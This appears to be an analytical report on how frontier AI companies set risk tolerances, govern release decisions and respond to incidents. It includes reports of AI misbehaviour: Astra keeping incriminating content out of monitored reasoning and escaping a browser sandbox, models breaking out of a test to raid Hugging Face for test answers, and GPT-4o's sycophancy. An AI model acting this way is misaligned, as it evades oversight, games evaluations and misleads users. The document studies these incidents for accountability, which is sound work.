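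OpenAI's staff are supposed to choose an "efficacy threshold" for each safeguard, so some targets may exist internally. Companies should publish such targets together with the tests, rather than as bare percentages, because the success rate of jailbreaks depends heavily on which ones the testers try.

### From a tolerance to a safeguard target

Suppose the developer decides that the e-mail agent may add at most $10 million a year to expected losses from fraud. Without safeguards, the fraud model put the increase at $25 million. The safeguards must therefore remove at least $15 million, or 60%. In general,

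minimum share to remove = 1 − (tolerance ÷ increase without safeguards)

The developer estimates that its controls stop 68%, which leaves $8 million, so Helen Marsh can accept the risk. But the answer depends on the guess that 3% of criminal campaigns succeed with the agent's help:

| Success rate with the agent | Increase without safeguards | Minimum share to remove | Does 68% suffice? |
|---|---|---|---|
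| 2% | $10 million | 0% | Yes |
| 3% | $25 million | 60% | Yes |
| 4% | $40 million | 75% | No |
| 6% | $70 million | 86% | No |

The developer also has to decide what the $10 million covers. If it includes the $2 million a year from leaked files, only $8 million is left for fraud. The safeguards would then have to remove 68% of the fraud losses, which is exactly what they now achieve, so there would be no margin for error.

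The same formula explains the register's rule that controls must stop 80% of staged frauds once more than 20 suspicious accounts appear in a month. Last month there were 12, and the estimated increase in losses was $25 million. If losses rise in proportion to these accounts, 24 accounts would mean an increase of $50 million, and the safeguards would have to remove 80% of it. The developer applies the stricter target from 21 accounts, which leaves a small margin.

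To use the tolerance, the developer would have to measure several things that no capability test covers. It would need reports from banks and victims to estimate how many campaigns use the agent, how many succeed and what they cost. It would also need to stage enough frauds to estimate how often its controls stop them. If the controls stop 68 out of 100, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from just under 60% to the high seventies, so the developer couldn't be confident of meeting even the 60% target. If they stop the same share of 400, the bottom of the range rises to about 63%. The people staging the frauds should not know what the monitoring looks for, because most real criminals won't either, at least at first.

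No comparable records exist for catastrophes, so a company would have to work with a wide range of estimates. Suppose it tolerates a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of a mass-casualty attack and estimates the chance without safeguards at between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100,000. Its safeguards would have to prevent 90% of attacks if the highest estimate is right, though it would need none if the lowest is. A cautious company would aim for 90%, and critics could dispute its estimates rather than how to interpret the word "meaningful".

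### Marginal risk and the ratchet

Several companies allow themselves to relax their safeguards if competitors have weaker ones. Under OpenAI's framework, the company may lower its requirements if another developer releases a model with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards. To do so, OpenAI must rigorously confirm the facts, judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, acknowledge the change publicly and stay more protective than the other developer. Fortune (2025) reported that this version of the framework split safety and security experts when OpenAI published it.

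The clause has some logic, because if criminals can get the same help from a competitor's unprotected model, strict safeguards will mostly send them there while inconveniencing honest customers. The Frontier Model Forum also points out that fixed thresholds could put careful companies at a disadvantage.

When several companies reason this way, their safeguards can all get weaker. Suppose the safeguards of companies A, B and C stop 90%, 80% and 70% of attacks. A and B compare themselves with C and drop to 75%, which is still more protective. C is now only 5 points behind the leader instead of 20, so it sees little harm in dropping to 60% to save money. A and B can then drop to 65%. Each company can truthfully report that each of its steps added little risk, but all three now stop fewer than the 70% of attacks that the weakest safeguards stopped at the start.

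OpenAI's condition that its safeguards must stay more protective than the competitor's slows this process but can't stop it, because the competitor can keep weakening its own. The condition on overall risk could stop it, provided that OpenAI measures any increase against the level of risk before the competitor's release. If it uses the level after the release, the baseline gets worse each time.

Companies already set some thresholds against a fixed year. OpenAI's biology threshold uses the tools available in 2021 as its baseline, and Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons uses the best AI models of 2023. Companies could judge their safeguards against a fixed year too.

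Anthropic relies on disclosure instead. If it finds that the risk from the whole industry is high and goes ahead partly because its own contribution is small, its Risk Report must compare its safeguards with competitors', explain the benefits of continuing and describe its efforts to press for regulation. It also promises to acknowledge when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms. These disclosures would at least let readers see the level of accepted risk rising.

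### Looser wording between versions

Standards can also fall without any competitor, when a company rewrites its own thresholds. Google DeepMind made several of its commitments less specific in 2025:

| Subject | Version 2.0 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| AI research threshold | Substantial acceleration, for example double the 2020–2024 rate | Substantial acceleration from "historical rates" |
| Cyber thresholds | Two, with numerical benchmarks | One shared definition |
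| Comparison with competitors | No provision | Can help to justify a release |
| Monitoring after release | Lists the evidence to use, such as attempted misuse | "Post-market monitoring" |

The change to the research threshold is only a few words long, but a model would have to achieve much more to cross the threshold if the "historical" period comes to include years when AI was already speeding up research.

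xAI committed in February 2025 to have outsiders test its safeguards. In its August version, it wrote only that it "may" give outside testers or government agencies unredacted versions of its publications. Its draft framework also had specific capability thresholds. According to Stelling and colleagues, Grok 4 exceeded the draft's cyber thresholds when xAI released it in July, and the final version a month later no longer contained them. xAI may have concluded that the draft thresholds were too low to indicate real danger, which would be a legitimate reason to change them. But it gave no explanation, so nobody outside can distinguish that from removing a limit because a product had passed it.

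### The argument over Anthropic's third version

Anthropic explained its own February 2026 retreat at length. It described the previous version of its policy as a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures to keep the risk acceptable. The new version dropped that wording. Anthropic now only recommends some safeguards to the industry, including security strong enough to stop a state from stealing a model.

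Its main reason was the collective-action problem. A developer that pauses alone lets the least careful developers set the pace and, in Anthropic's view, loses its ability to do safety research. Everyone would be safer if all the leading companies paused, but no single company can make that happen.

The argument depends on the assumptions that competitors would not slow down in response and that the world is safer with Anthropic at the frontier. Anthropic has an obvious commercial interest in believing both, though that doesn't make them false.

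GovAI researchers Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund had a "rather negative" first reaction to the change but came to defend it, with reservations. They point out that the old promise was never unconditional. The first version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency. The second broadened this to any case in which a competitor was about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards. In their view, Anthropic could keep the promise and fall behind, keep it and use the exception, or drop it and explain why. Using the exception would have given the company a reason to argue that its added risk was small even when it wasn't. Anthropic also argued that the old policy discouraged it from declaring that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so triggered very expensive requirements.

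On their account, the biggest change is the starting point. Anthropic used to begin with strong safeguards and could lower them if competitors did not match them. It now begins with weaker ones and strengthens them if competitors strengthen theirs or if it has a clear lead. It has kept the safeguards already in place and promised to make a significant effort to match any competitor's clearly better safeguard that it could adopt at similar cost.

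Williams and Freund still see losses. A company that paused would credibly signal that the danger was serious, and might prompt governments to act. A company that reported an unacceptable risk and then justified a release would not have the same effect. Other companies might also copy the weaker promises without the new reports. If only regulation can solve the problem, Anthropic should, by its own reasoning, push harder for it.

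Some critics object more to the broken promise than to the new policy. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many people had relied on the earlier commitments when making important decisions, and he describes flexibility as the new policy's basic principle. Williams and Freund partly agree, since many readers thought the promise to pause was binding and Anthropic did not correct them.

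The collective-action argument is strong against a promise to stop alone for as long as it takes, but much weaker against shorter delays, which reduce a company's lead by a few weeks. Anthropic could also have made less demanding promises that don't depend on competitors, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals, which Williams and Freund suggest.

### Astra and the Critical threshold

In August 2026, one competitor, OpenAI, slowed down. Overnight on 6 August, it concluded that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, a model still in development. No OpenAI model had previously come this close to the company's highest threshold.

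| Date | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| 7 August | Announced the finding; paused Astra work that did not meet stricter security rules |
| 18 August | Reported that its largest planned training run was on hold and many Astra workloads were still paused |
| 28 August | Restarted the large training run |
| 1 September | Judged that Astra was Critical and that its safeguards were sufficient |
| 3 September | Released the model as GPT-6 Astra |

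OpenAI took precautions with its Astra model before it was sure they were needed. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced isolated testing environments, stronger encryption of the model's weights and monitoring of all Astra's actions as an agent. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company would slow development until it had the right safeguards.

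OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that, of these measures, monitoring alone used computing power equal to about 20% of that used by the activity it covered. Not all of the delay was due to the threshold. OpenAI paused some training for two weeks because of a separate incident, in which another of its models had broken into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face.

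It is less clear whether OpenAI followed its own rule. Its framework requires it to "halt further development" of a model with Critical capability until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. The forum post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* pointed out in April 2025 that OpenAI had not specified any. OpenAI expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical capability. On 18 August 2026, Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* reported that the company was still rewriting it.

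OpenAI paused only the work on Astra that failed the new security rules and continued the rest. The framework can be read as allowing this, because OpenAI had not yet determined that Astra was Critical and the new rules could count as the missing standard. It can also be read more strictly, as requiring a company that can't rule out Critical capability to stop work until it has written the standard. This ambiguity is a serious weakness in a rule for the most dangerous models.

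The wording of the threshold also left a lot to judgement. Astra got a perfect score on a public test of turning known flaws into working attacks, but OpenAI suspected that the model had seen some of the answers in training, so it built a second test from 20 recently disclosed flaws. During that test, Astra discovered and used two previously unknown flaws. In separate trials led by experts, it broke out of a well-protected browser and took full control of an operating system. OpenAI decided that these results were enough to meet a threshold that refers to "many" critical systems. OpenAI interpreted the vague wording cautiously, but another company could have cited the same word to decide that Astra fell short.

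OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) presents the company's case for releasing Astra. The model refused 91.5% of the requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for the previous model. In tests that tempted the models to attack surrounding systems instead of doing their assigned task, the previous model attempted an attack in 56% of cases and Astra in none. OpenAI also limited access to the most advanced cyber abilities, starting with a small group of testers.

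These are clear improvements, but OpenAI didn't state what result would have been too low. Even with a refusal rate of 91.5%, an attacker can try again. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, someone who made 20 attempts would have an 83% chance of getting through at least once. The real chance should be much lower, because OpenAI also uses classifiers and watches for suspicious accounts. The company tests its safeguards against persistent attackers too. But without a stated risk tolerance, readers can't work out how good the whole set of safeguards needed to be.

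They would particularly want to know because one safeguard had become less reliable. OpenAI monitors Astra's chain of thought, the written reasoning the model produces before it acts, and found that Astra was better than its predecessor at keeping incriminating information out of that reasoning. But OpenAI saw this mainly when testers told Astra to evade monitoring, and Astra broke fewer safety restrictions overall.

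Anthropic reached a different decision that month. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that Anthropic saw no need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its August Risk Report, and called this a reversal of the two companies' usual roles. The models and their safeguards differ, so both companies may have been right. To compare the decisions, an outsider would need to know how much risk each company was willing to accept, and neither has published a figure.

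## Accountability for risk decisions

Suppose the e-mail agent's developer adopts the limit of $10 million a year in extra fraud losses, then wants to release a version that runs on a stronger model. The product team expects criminals' campaigns to succeed 3.4% of the time with the new version, which would leave $9.9 million in losses after safeguards. An analyst in another department thinks 4% is more realistic, which would leave $12.8 million. A competitor launched a similar agent last week. Somebody has to choose between the estimates, and that choice effectively decides whether the developer releases the new version.

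### The three lines model

Banks and many other large companies divide responsibility for managing risk using the three lines model. The Institute of Internal Auditors published the current version in 2020. The first line is the people who build and run a product, who are responsible for its risks because they can change it. The second line is a risk function that advises them and challenges their estimates. The third line is internal auditors, who check whether everyone else is doing what they claim to do. The auditors report to the board of directors so that the chief executive can't suppress a bad finding.

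In the dispute over the new agent, the first line includes the product team and Helen Marsh, who owns the fraud risk. They write the estimate, run the sign-up check and monitoring, and propose a release date. They know the product best, but they have the most to gain from launching it.

The risk officer, who doesn't report to the head of product, asks where the 3.4% came from. She also learns that the team staged its test frauds with the old model and assumed the controls would stop the same 68% with the new one. She asks for a new test and suggests limiting how many strangers a new account can message until the results are in. If the team refuses, she sends her objection to the chief executive and the board in writing.

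The auditors examine 50 recent accounts rather than choosing between the estimates of 3.4% and 4%. They find that six accounts never went through the sign-up check because the sales team had arranged an exemption for large customers, which neither estimate reflected.

The three lines model doesn't specify who has the final say when people disagree about a risk. A risk officer normally advises, and the chief executive decides unless the company has given the officer a veto. The developer could adopt a rule that a risk owner may accept a risk within the limit but only the board may accept one above it. The developer would also need to specify whose estimate determines whether a risk is within the limit. Otherwise, the product team could avoid going to the board by keeping its estimate at 3.4%.

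### Who decides at Anthropic and OpenAI

At Anthropic, subject experts draft each Risk Report and colleagues look for weaknesses in it. The report and their comments go to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy. These two decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether development or deployment can go ahead. They then send their decision, the report and the internal comments to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outside trustees that appoints some of the directors.

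Sending the comments to the directors is a good provision because it lets them see which objections the executives overruled, but they see the comments only after the decision. The board and the Trust have to approve a report only when marginal risk plays a major role in the case for going ahead. That exception is well chosen, since executives under commercial pressure will find it easy to believe that their own model adds little to the danger from other companies' models.

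The Responsible Scaling Officer at Anthropic has duties that belong to different lines of the Three Lines model. The officer approves releases, interprets the policy, oversees the resources for carrying it out and receives reports of possible breaches, and so would sometimes be checking their own decisions. Anthropic also doesn't explain what happens if the officer and the chief executive disagree. If both have to agree, the officer has a veto, which would be unusual power for a risk officer.

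OpenAI separates advice from decisions more clearly. Under its Preparedness Framework, the Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, and the chief executive or a designee makes the final decision and accepts any residual risk. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review these decisions, and the board can reverse them.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Makes the final decision | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Chief executive or a designated person |
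| Advises or challenges | Internal reviewers and, usually, trusted outsiders | Safety Advisory Group and, if OpenAI chooses, outside experts |
| Must also approve | Board and Trust, if marginal risk is central to the case | Nobody named |
| Can overrule | Not stated | Board |
| Oversees changes to the policy | Board approves them after consulting the Trust | Two boards receive material changes to the Frontier Governance Framework |

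The last row lists two boards because OpenAI divides legal responsibility between two companies. OpenAI OpCo, the American one, is responsible for complying with California's law. OpenAI Ireland provides the models in the European Union, and its directors oversee the risks "for EU purposes". OpenAI doesn't explain what would happen if OpenAI Ireland's directors rejected a risk that the chief executive had accepted. They might be able to keep the model off the European market, but that would do little to protect Europeans from an engineered epidemic, which could spread to Europe even if only Americans could use the model.

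A board can usually dismiss a chief executive whatever the safety policy says, but it can only use that power over a release if it hears about a dispute in time. Anthropic doesn't publish a Risk Report with every model. For some models that it starts using internally between reports, it promises to explain the decision in the next report, by which time its staff may have relied on the model for months.

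### Other companies and the governance scores

G42's framework gives oversight of its most capable models to a Frontier AI Governance Board. Its members are senior staff, including the general counsel and the head of technology risk, rather than company directors. They can bring a view from outside the teams that build the models, but they still work for management. Google DeepMind leaves risk decisions to a governance function it doesn't name, so an outsider can't tell whether the people who accept a risk also run the product that creates it.

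In the study by Stelling and colleagues, governance had the widest gap between the median score (20%) and the peer ceiling (75%). The median score for having an executive risk officer was 0%, and only Anthropic describes a similar position. The frameworks contain little on internal audit and often leave unclear who makes the final decision or holds a veto.

Because the scores cover only documents, a zero on internal audit may just mean that a company has auditors but hasn't given them a written role in checking AI risk. Extending their work to AI risk would cost fairly little, although the company would need to hire people who understand the models.

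*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's commentary on the report, describes a recent eleven-month gap in the classifiers that guard against chemical and biological weapons. Auditors look for this kind of lapse, but Anthropic had not noticed it earlier. Someone responsible for testing every listed control each quarter might have found it sooner.

### Reports from employees

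The engineer who set up the sales team's exemption would have known about it long before any auditor. Under Anthropic's policy, staff can report possible breaches anonymously, either to the Responsible Scaling Officer or to at least one executive who doesn't report to that officer. A complaint about the officer must go to at least one director. Anthropic promises to investigate, protect the person who reported from retaliation, and update the board every quarter, including on complaints that proved unfounded. If a complaint is substantiated and involves a material safety risk, the company must tell the board promptly and may tell the public.

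Anthropic also promises not to use non-disparagement agreements, which bar people from criticising a company, in a way that could discourage current or former employees from publicly raising safety concerns. Such an agreement also may not require anyone to keep its existence secret.

Employees can only report what they know about. At least 200 Anthropic employees receive the full Risk Report, and other staff with regular clearance get a version with minimal redactions. Until July 2026, all staff with regular clearance were supposed to get the full report. Anthropic narrowed the group because the company was growing and some of the information was very sensitive. That is reasonable, but 200 people will be a shrinking share of the staff as the company grows.

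The procedure covers breaches of the policy. If the executives followed every step and still made a reckless decision, an employee would have no breach to report. The employee could criticise the decision publicly, but this could harm their career, and they would not be free to reveal confidential evidence.

### Anthropic's terms for outside review

Anthropic calls outside review of its Risk Reports an experiment, since no established organisations or procedures exist for it. A full review is compulsory only if the report covers a model that crosses the threshold for automated AI research and is so heavily redacted that readers of the public version could not meaningfully judge its conclusions. The chief executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, the board or the Trust can each decide that the redactions are that heavy. The Trust can also request a review at any time.

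Anthropic met that threshold in November 2026, so it will probably have to submit its next report to an outside reviewer if the report is heavily redacted.

The terms of a full review are fairly demanding:

- Reviewers must have experience of testing for dangerous abilities, and their income and reputation must not depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies.
- The reviewing organisation can't have a financial interest in Anthropic. The individual reviewers and their superiors can't have one either, and they can't be relatives, partners or housemates of anyone who works there.
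- Anthropic consults the board about the choice of reviewer, and the Trust must approve it.
- Each part of the report goes to at least one reviewer, with redactions only where the law or the protection of Anthropic's legal rights requires them.
- Anthropic asks for public comments within 30 days. Reviewers must protect confidential information but may otherwise publish what they like, including criticism of the redactions.

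The reviewer receives the report within a week of the board receiving it, after the executives have made their decision. A bad review could embarrass Anthropic and influence what it does next, but the policy doesn't require the company to wait for a review before going ahead.

Anthropic also commissions a third party about once a year to check whether it followed the policy's main procedures. This review covers "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". A reviewer with the same brief at the e-mail agent's developer would confirm that the product team had written down its 3.4% estimate and sent it to the right people, but wouldn't assess whether the estimate was too low.

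OpenAI's commitment to outside review is weaker. In May 2026, OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) said that outside evaluations play "a critical role" in safety. But the company's Frontier Governance Framework, dated a day earlier, said only that OpenAI "may solicit" input from outside experts.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR's several reviews of Anthropic's risk claims are the best evidence of what outside review can do. The first was its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), and both organisations revised their documents during that pilot. In its review of the February 2026 report, METR (2026) found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion about automated research. METR expected the company to update the public version.

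The August 2026 report rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models as "low" as of July, up from "very low" in February. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined this claim for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They had only the internal version of the report, and they call their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic had the right to redact the review or veto its publication. It redacted nothing, and METR changed none of its conclusions while Anthropic reviewed the text.

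METR's best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models weren't yet capable enough to do catastrophic harm and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. Jurkovic and colleagues judged the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

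METR agreed with the rating but not with much of the case for it. This matters for the next report because models are becoming more capable. If Anthropic's methods can't detect a higher risk, the company could conclude that the risk is still low when it no longer is.

METR has since gained much more access. In a Japanese news report, Akinai Kanehiro (2026) describes an arrangement that Anthropic announced on 15 October. Six METR staff can use Anthropic's internal tools and systems almost as freely as its own risk assessment team, and the company can't veto publication of their risk analysis.

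The public didn't see more of the evidence even though METR had better access to it. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors speed up. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose that the redactions mattered, but readers have to trust its judgement about the evidence they can't see.

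METR used the same access for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). The review agreed that the risk had been low in July but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Within days, Anthropic itself found that it had met the threshold. But the company had reported a significant acceleration before the review came out, so it is hard to tell how much METR contributed to that finding.

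### How independent is METR?

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not a meaningful check because it has too few staff, is too close to Anthropic and has no authority that Anthropic couldn't take away. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a building with some of them. Gyges says an accountant with ties like these would probably have to withdraw from an audit.

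Anthropic's rules for reviewers exclude relatives, partners and housemates, but would allow friends and people who share an office building. METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, but companies give it model access and tokens, the units in which they meter use. This work would be much harder if a company withdrew the access and tokens.

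METR has nevertheless criticised Anthropic's evidence repeatedly and strongly, which a captured reviewer would be unlikely to do. The objection about authority is harder to answer. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place in banks. But a bank can't remove its supervisor, and the supervisor's agency can order the bank to change its practices, whereas METR can only publish its findings.

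Google, Meta and OpenAI joined Anthropic in the pilot for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which assessed the risk from AI agents that the companies use internally. But *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?*, a study of 75 system cards, found that 68% of the 519 evaluations were internal and that some of the outside evaluators had funding from developers they helped to assess.

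### What companies do with outside findings

For the Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, Casper, Singh and colleagues (2026) collected 1,120 findings from 449 evaluation reports published between March 2023 and August 2026. They judged that 179 findings met their criteria for significant risk. For each of these, they looked for a specific and proportionate public response from the company, such as a new safeguard or a restriction on access, that it explicitly linked to the finding.

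They found none for 154 of the 179, or 86%. Of 211 adverse findings the researchers could track, 40 had some documented influence on government policy, and only one of those cases involved binding action.

Companies may have fixed some of the problems counted in the 86% quietly, or without crediting whoever found them, and security teams often have good reasons not to advertise a weakness. But evaluators and the public then can't check whether the company did anything. When auditors find the sales team's exemption at the e-mail agent's developer, the board can set a deadline for ending it and send the auditors back to check that it has ended. Casper and colleagues recommend similar formal steps for AI, including a required response, verification and follow-up, based on how other industries handle such findings.

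### Hollow structures and the need for speed

A company can have all these structures and still make bad decisions. Lehman Brothers had a chief risk officer and a board committee on risk, and it went bankrupt in 2008. Formal power can also be hard to use. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. Most of the staff threatened to leave, and Altman returned within a week with a mostly new board. The dispute wasn't about a particular release, but any director who considers overruling a chief executive on safety will remember it.

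These cases show that a company needs more than an organisation chart. It can test whether its structure works by reviewing past decisions. If the risk officer has objected to twelve releases in three years and every one went ahead unchanged, either the objections were poor or they were ignored. The board should find out which, and to do that it needs a record of the objections.

Young companies object that they need to move quickly. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that Amodei defended the looser commitments in the latest version of Anthropic's policy as necessary for flexibility. A start-up with 30 employees would waste money on three separate departments. It could instead give one person outside the product team the right to take objections to the board, and hire an outside auditor for two weeks a year.

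The argument is much weaker for the leading developers. Anthropic has filed to sell shares to the public, and companies at that stage routinely build far larger financial controls. Clear authority can also save time, because nobody has to work out during an emergency who can stop a training run. OpenAI, for instance, announced its partial pause on Astra within a day.

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, the researcher Ajeya Cotra (2026) worries that talk of auditing is premature, because companies don't make standard claims about risk that anyone could cleanly confirm or refute. An auditor can check a claim that controls stopped 68 of 100 staged frauds, but can do little to verify a claim that risk is "low". This is a good reason not to treat an audit as proof of safety, but auditors could still do useful work now by checking that safeguards are running and that promised tests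 took place.

### Named owners and the power to refuse

Better risk identification would give auditors more to check, because each entry in a risk register contains claims they can test. Each entry also has a named owner, while the companies' policies mostly don't assign owners to individual risks. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer is responsible for the whole policy, but the policy doesn't name someone responsible for each threat model. Without an owner for each risk, everyone involved in a release can reasonably assume that a colleague is watching the biological risk or the monitoring of internal agents.

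At the e-mail agent's developer, Helen Marsh is named as the owner of the fraud entry, so the risk officer knows whom to question about the 3.4%. If the new test supports the higher estimate, Marsh has to record that losses would exceed the limit, but doing so doesn't stop the launch. If the chief executive can release the agent anyway without telling anyone, Marsh's ownership mainly determines who gets the blame.

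The board would have to give her the power to refuse, because no method of finding hazards can do that. It could, for instance, rule that if a product's risk owner or the risk officer objects to a launch, nobody may launch the product until the directors have voted and the minutes record their reasons. The directors might still vote to launch, but they would know about the $12.8 million when they did.

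## Recent incidents as tests of risk identification

A company may fail to prevent a harm because nobody there thought of the risk, because staff knew about the risk but judged it too small, or because they saw the danger and carried on when no rule required them to stop. Better hazard analysis helps mainly when nobody has thought of the risk, and three recent cases show how often that was the problem. The questions for each case are whether the company had listed the risk, what signs came earlier, which method would plausibly have identified the risk, and whether anyone would have been required to act.

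### The flattering GPT-4o update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, that made it much more sycophantic. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The updated model flattered people, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). In one exchange, credited to Bloomberg in *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, a user pretending to have an eating disorder asked for encouragement, and ChatGPT wrote lines celebrating hunger. By Sunday 27 April OpenAI could see something was wrong, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version.

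OpenAI had already identified sycophancy as a risk. Its published rules for model behaviour discouraged it, staff had discussed the problem for some time, and researchers were studying emotional reliance on the model. But none of the tests before launch measured sycophancy. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users, along with some high-stakes subjects such as suicide.

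Before the launch, some expert testers warned that the update's behaviour "felt" slightly off. But it had done well on OpenAI's standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. OpenAI went with these results and launched the update, a decision it now describes as "the wrong call".

The cause was a combination of changes that had each looked beneficial. One of them rewarded the model for answers that users marked with a thumbs-up, and people sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Asking "what if users reward flattery?" in a SWIFT session on the training process might have revealed the problem, as might considering the changes together in an aspect-oriented analysis.

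OpenAI already knew that sycophancy was a risk, so a risk register would have helped more than a workshop to identify risks. An entry for sycophancy with no key risk indicator would have shown that nobody was measuring it. Even then, OpenAI would not have had to act, because problems with a model's general behaviour did not block a launch at the time. OpenAI has since added tests for sycophancy and promised to treat problems with hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as reasons to block a launch, even when the only evidence is an indirect measure or the testers' judgement.

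OpenAI doesn't report how often testers had made similar remarks about updates that turned out to be fine. It had released five major updates to GPT-4o in the previous year. The testers' unease in April was strong evidence of a problem if no other update had made them uneasy, but very weak evidence if every update had.

### Companion chatbots and vulnerable users

Character.AI lets people talk with invented characters, often for hours. In October 2024, Megan Garcia sued the company in Florida over the death of her 14-year-old son, who had killed himself that February after months of conversations with one of its characters. Other families brought similar cases. In January 2026, Character.AI and Google, which had licensed its technology and hired its founders, agreed to settle several of the cases, so no court decided whether the chatbots had caused the deaths.

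Warning signs about companion apps were public about a year before the Florida boy's death. In February 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered Replika, another companion app, to stop processing Italian users' data, citing risks to children and emotionally fragile people. The next month a Belgian newspaper reported that a man had killed himself after weeks of conversations with a chatbot on an app called Chai. Anyone at Character.AI who searched for incidents involving similar products could have found both within an hour.

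Character.AI is not among the twelve companies with safety frameworks that METR counted, so outsiders have no list of severe risks to check. The company's rules against content that promotes self-harm covered part of the danger, but Garcia's complaint also described a child's growing attachment to a character over many months. That kind of harm can build up without any single message breaking a rule, so testing one reply at a time would miss it. A team would have to simulate long relationships or monitor signs such as how many hours a day a teenager spends with one character.

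A safety framework might not have required anyone to act either. If a chatbot contributed to 60 deaths in 60 different towns over a year, the total would be far below the threshold of thousands in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, and no single incident would approach the 50-death threshold in its Frontier Governance Framework.

Most of Character.AI's later measures changed the product. It added a notice directing users to a suicide helpline, built a separate model for teenagers, and in November 2025 stopped under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its characters. In October 2025, OpenAI said it would expand its standard safety tests for new models to cover emotional reliance and mental health emergencies other than suicide. OpenAI's *Keeping users safe in the age of AI* (2025) also describes notifying parents in rare cases when its systems and trained reviewers detect possible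 signs of serious self-harm.

After the GPT-4o update, OpenAI wrote that it had not focused primarily on people's use of ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, and that such use had been less visible a year earlier. The danger therefore grew partly because people used the model differently, a change that a company looking only for new capabilities would miss.

### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

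In July 2026, OpenAI's models left the test environment during an internal test of their hacking ability and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for the answers to the test. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that the models took about 17,600 actions over two and a half days. They also reached accounts on other services and part of OpenAI's internal systems. OpenAI (2026) explained in its first account that, to measure the models' full ability, it had switched off the safeguards it uses for customers.

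OpenAI's framework only partly covered this risk. It tracked hacking ability, but required safeguards before release for models at the High level and during development only for models at the Critical level. OpenAI did not report a possible Critical model until August, when it made its finding about Astra. The framework also listed long-range autonomy and the undermining of safeguards, but only as Research Categories, which have no thresholds. None of these entries described damage caused by a test itself.

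Other publications had described a similar risk. The *Responsible capability scaling* chapter of the UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (October 2023) warned that a company could do harm merely by developing a high-risk system, for instance if the system "causes harm during internal deployment". *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) also listed harmful actions by autonomous systems among the dangers that can arise before release.

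OpenAI also had several warnings of its own:

| When | Warning | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Months before | Two employees told executives that monitoring during tests was inadequate | Executives said that the tests had to move quickly to meet release dates |
| Late May | A team saw agents using the internet without permission | Testing continued |
| 27 June | A security tool flagged suspicious activity by agents | On-call staff decided that the test did not need to stop |
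| July | The models broke into Hugging Face | At least a week passed between the first problematic behaviour and OpenAI's discovery that its own models were responsible |

The employees' warning comes from a New York Times investigation, which The Straits Times published as *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026). The two warnings in May and June come from OpenAI's technical report, which Axios covered in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). OpenAI concedes in the report that, in hindsight, some of the early signals could have led it to respond sooner.

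The report also describes a training run in which agents increasingly learned to look for weaknesses in their surroundings when their permitted tools were missing or broken. Some then received a reward for finishing the task, which can teach a model to do the same again. A failure mode and effects analysis of the training process might have caught this, because rewarding a model for using a forbidden method is a failure at an identifiable step.

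System-theoretic process analysis seems the best match for the rest. A team using it would have mapped who could stop a test and what those people would see, then asked what would happen if they failed to stop it in time. To answer that, the team would have had to examine the monitoring. OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring on the activities it considered most dangerous, which were internal use of its leading models and their large training runs. It had not covered every test and training run in which models used tools.

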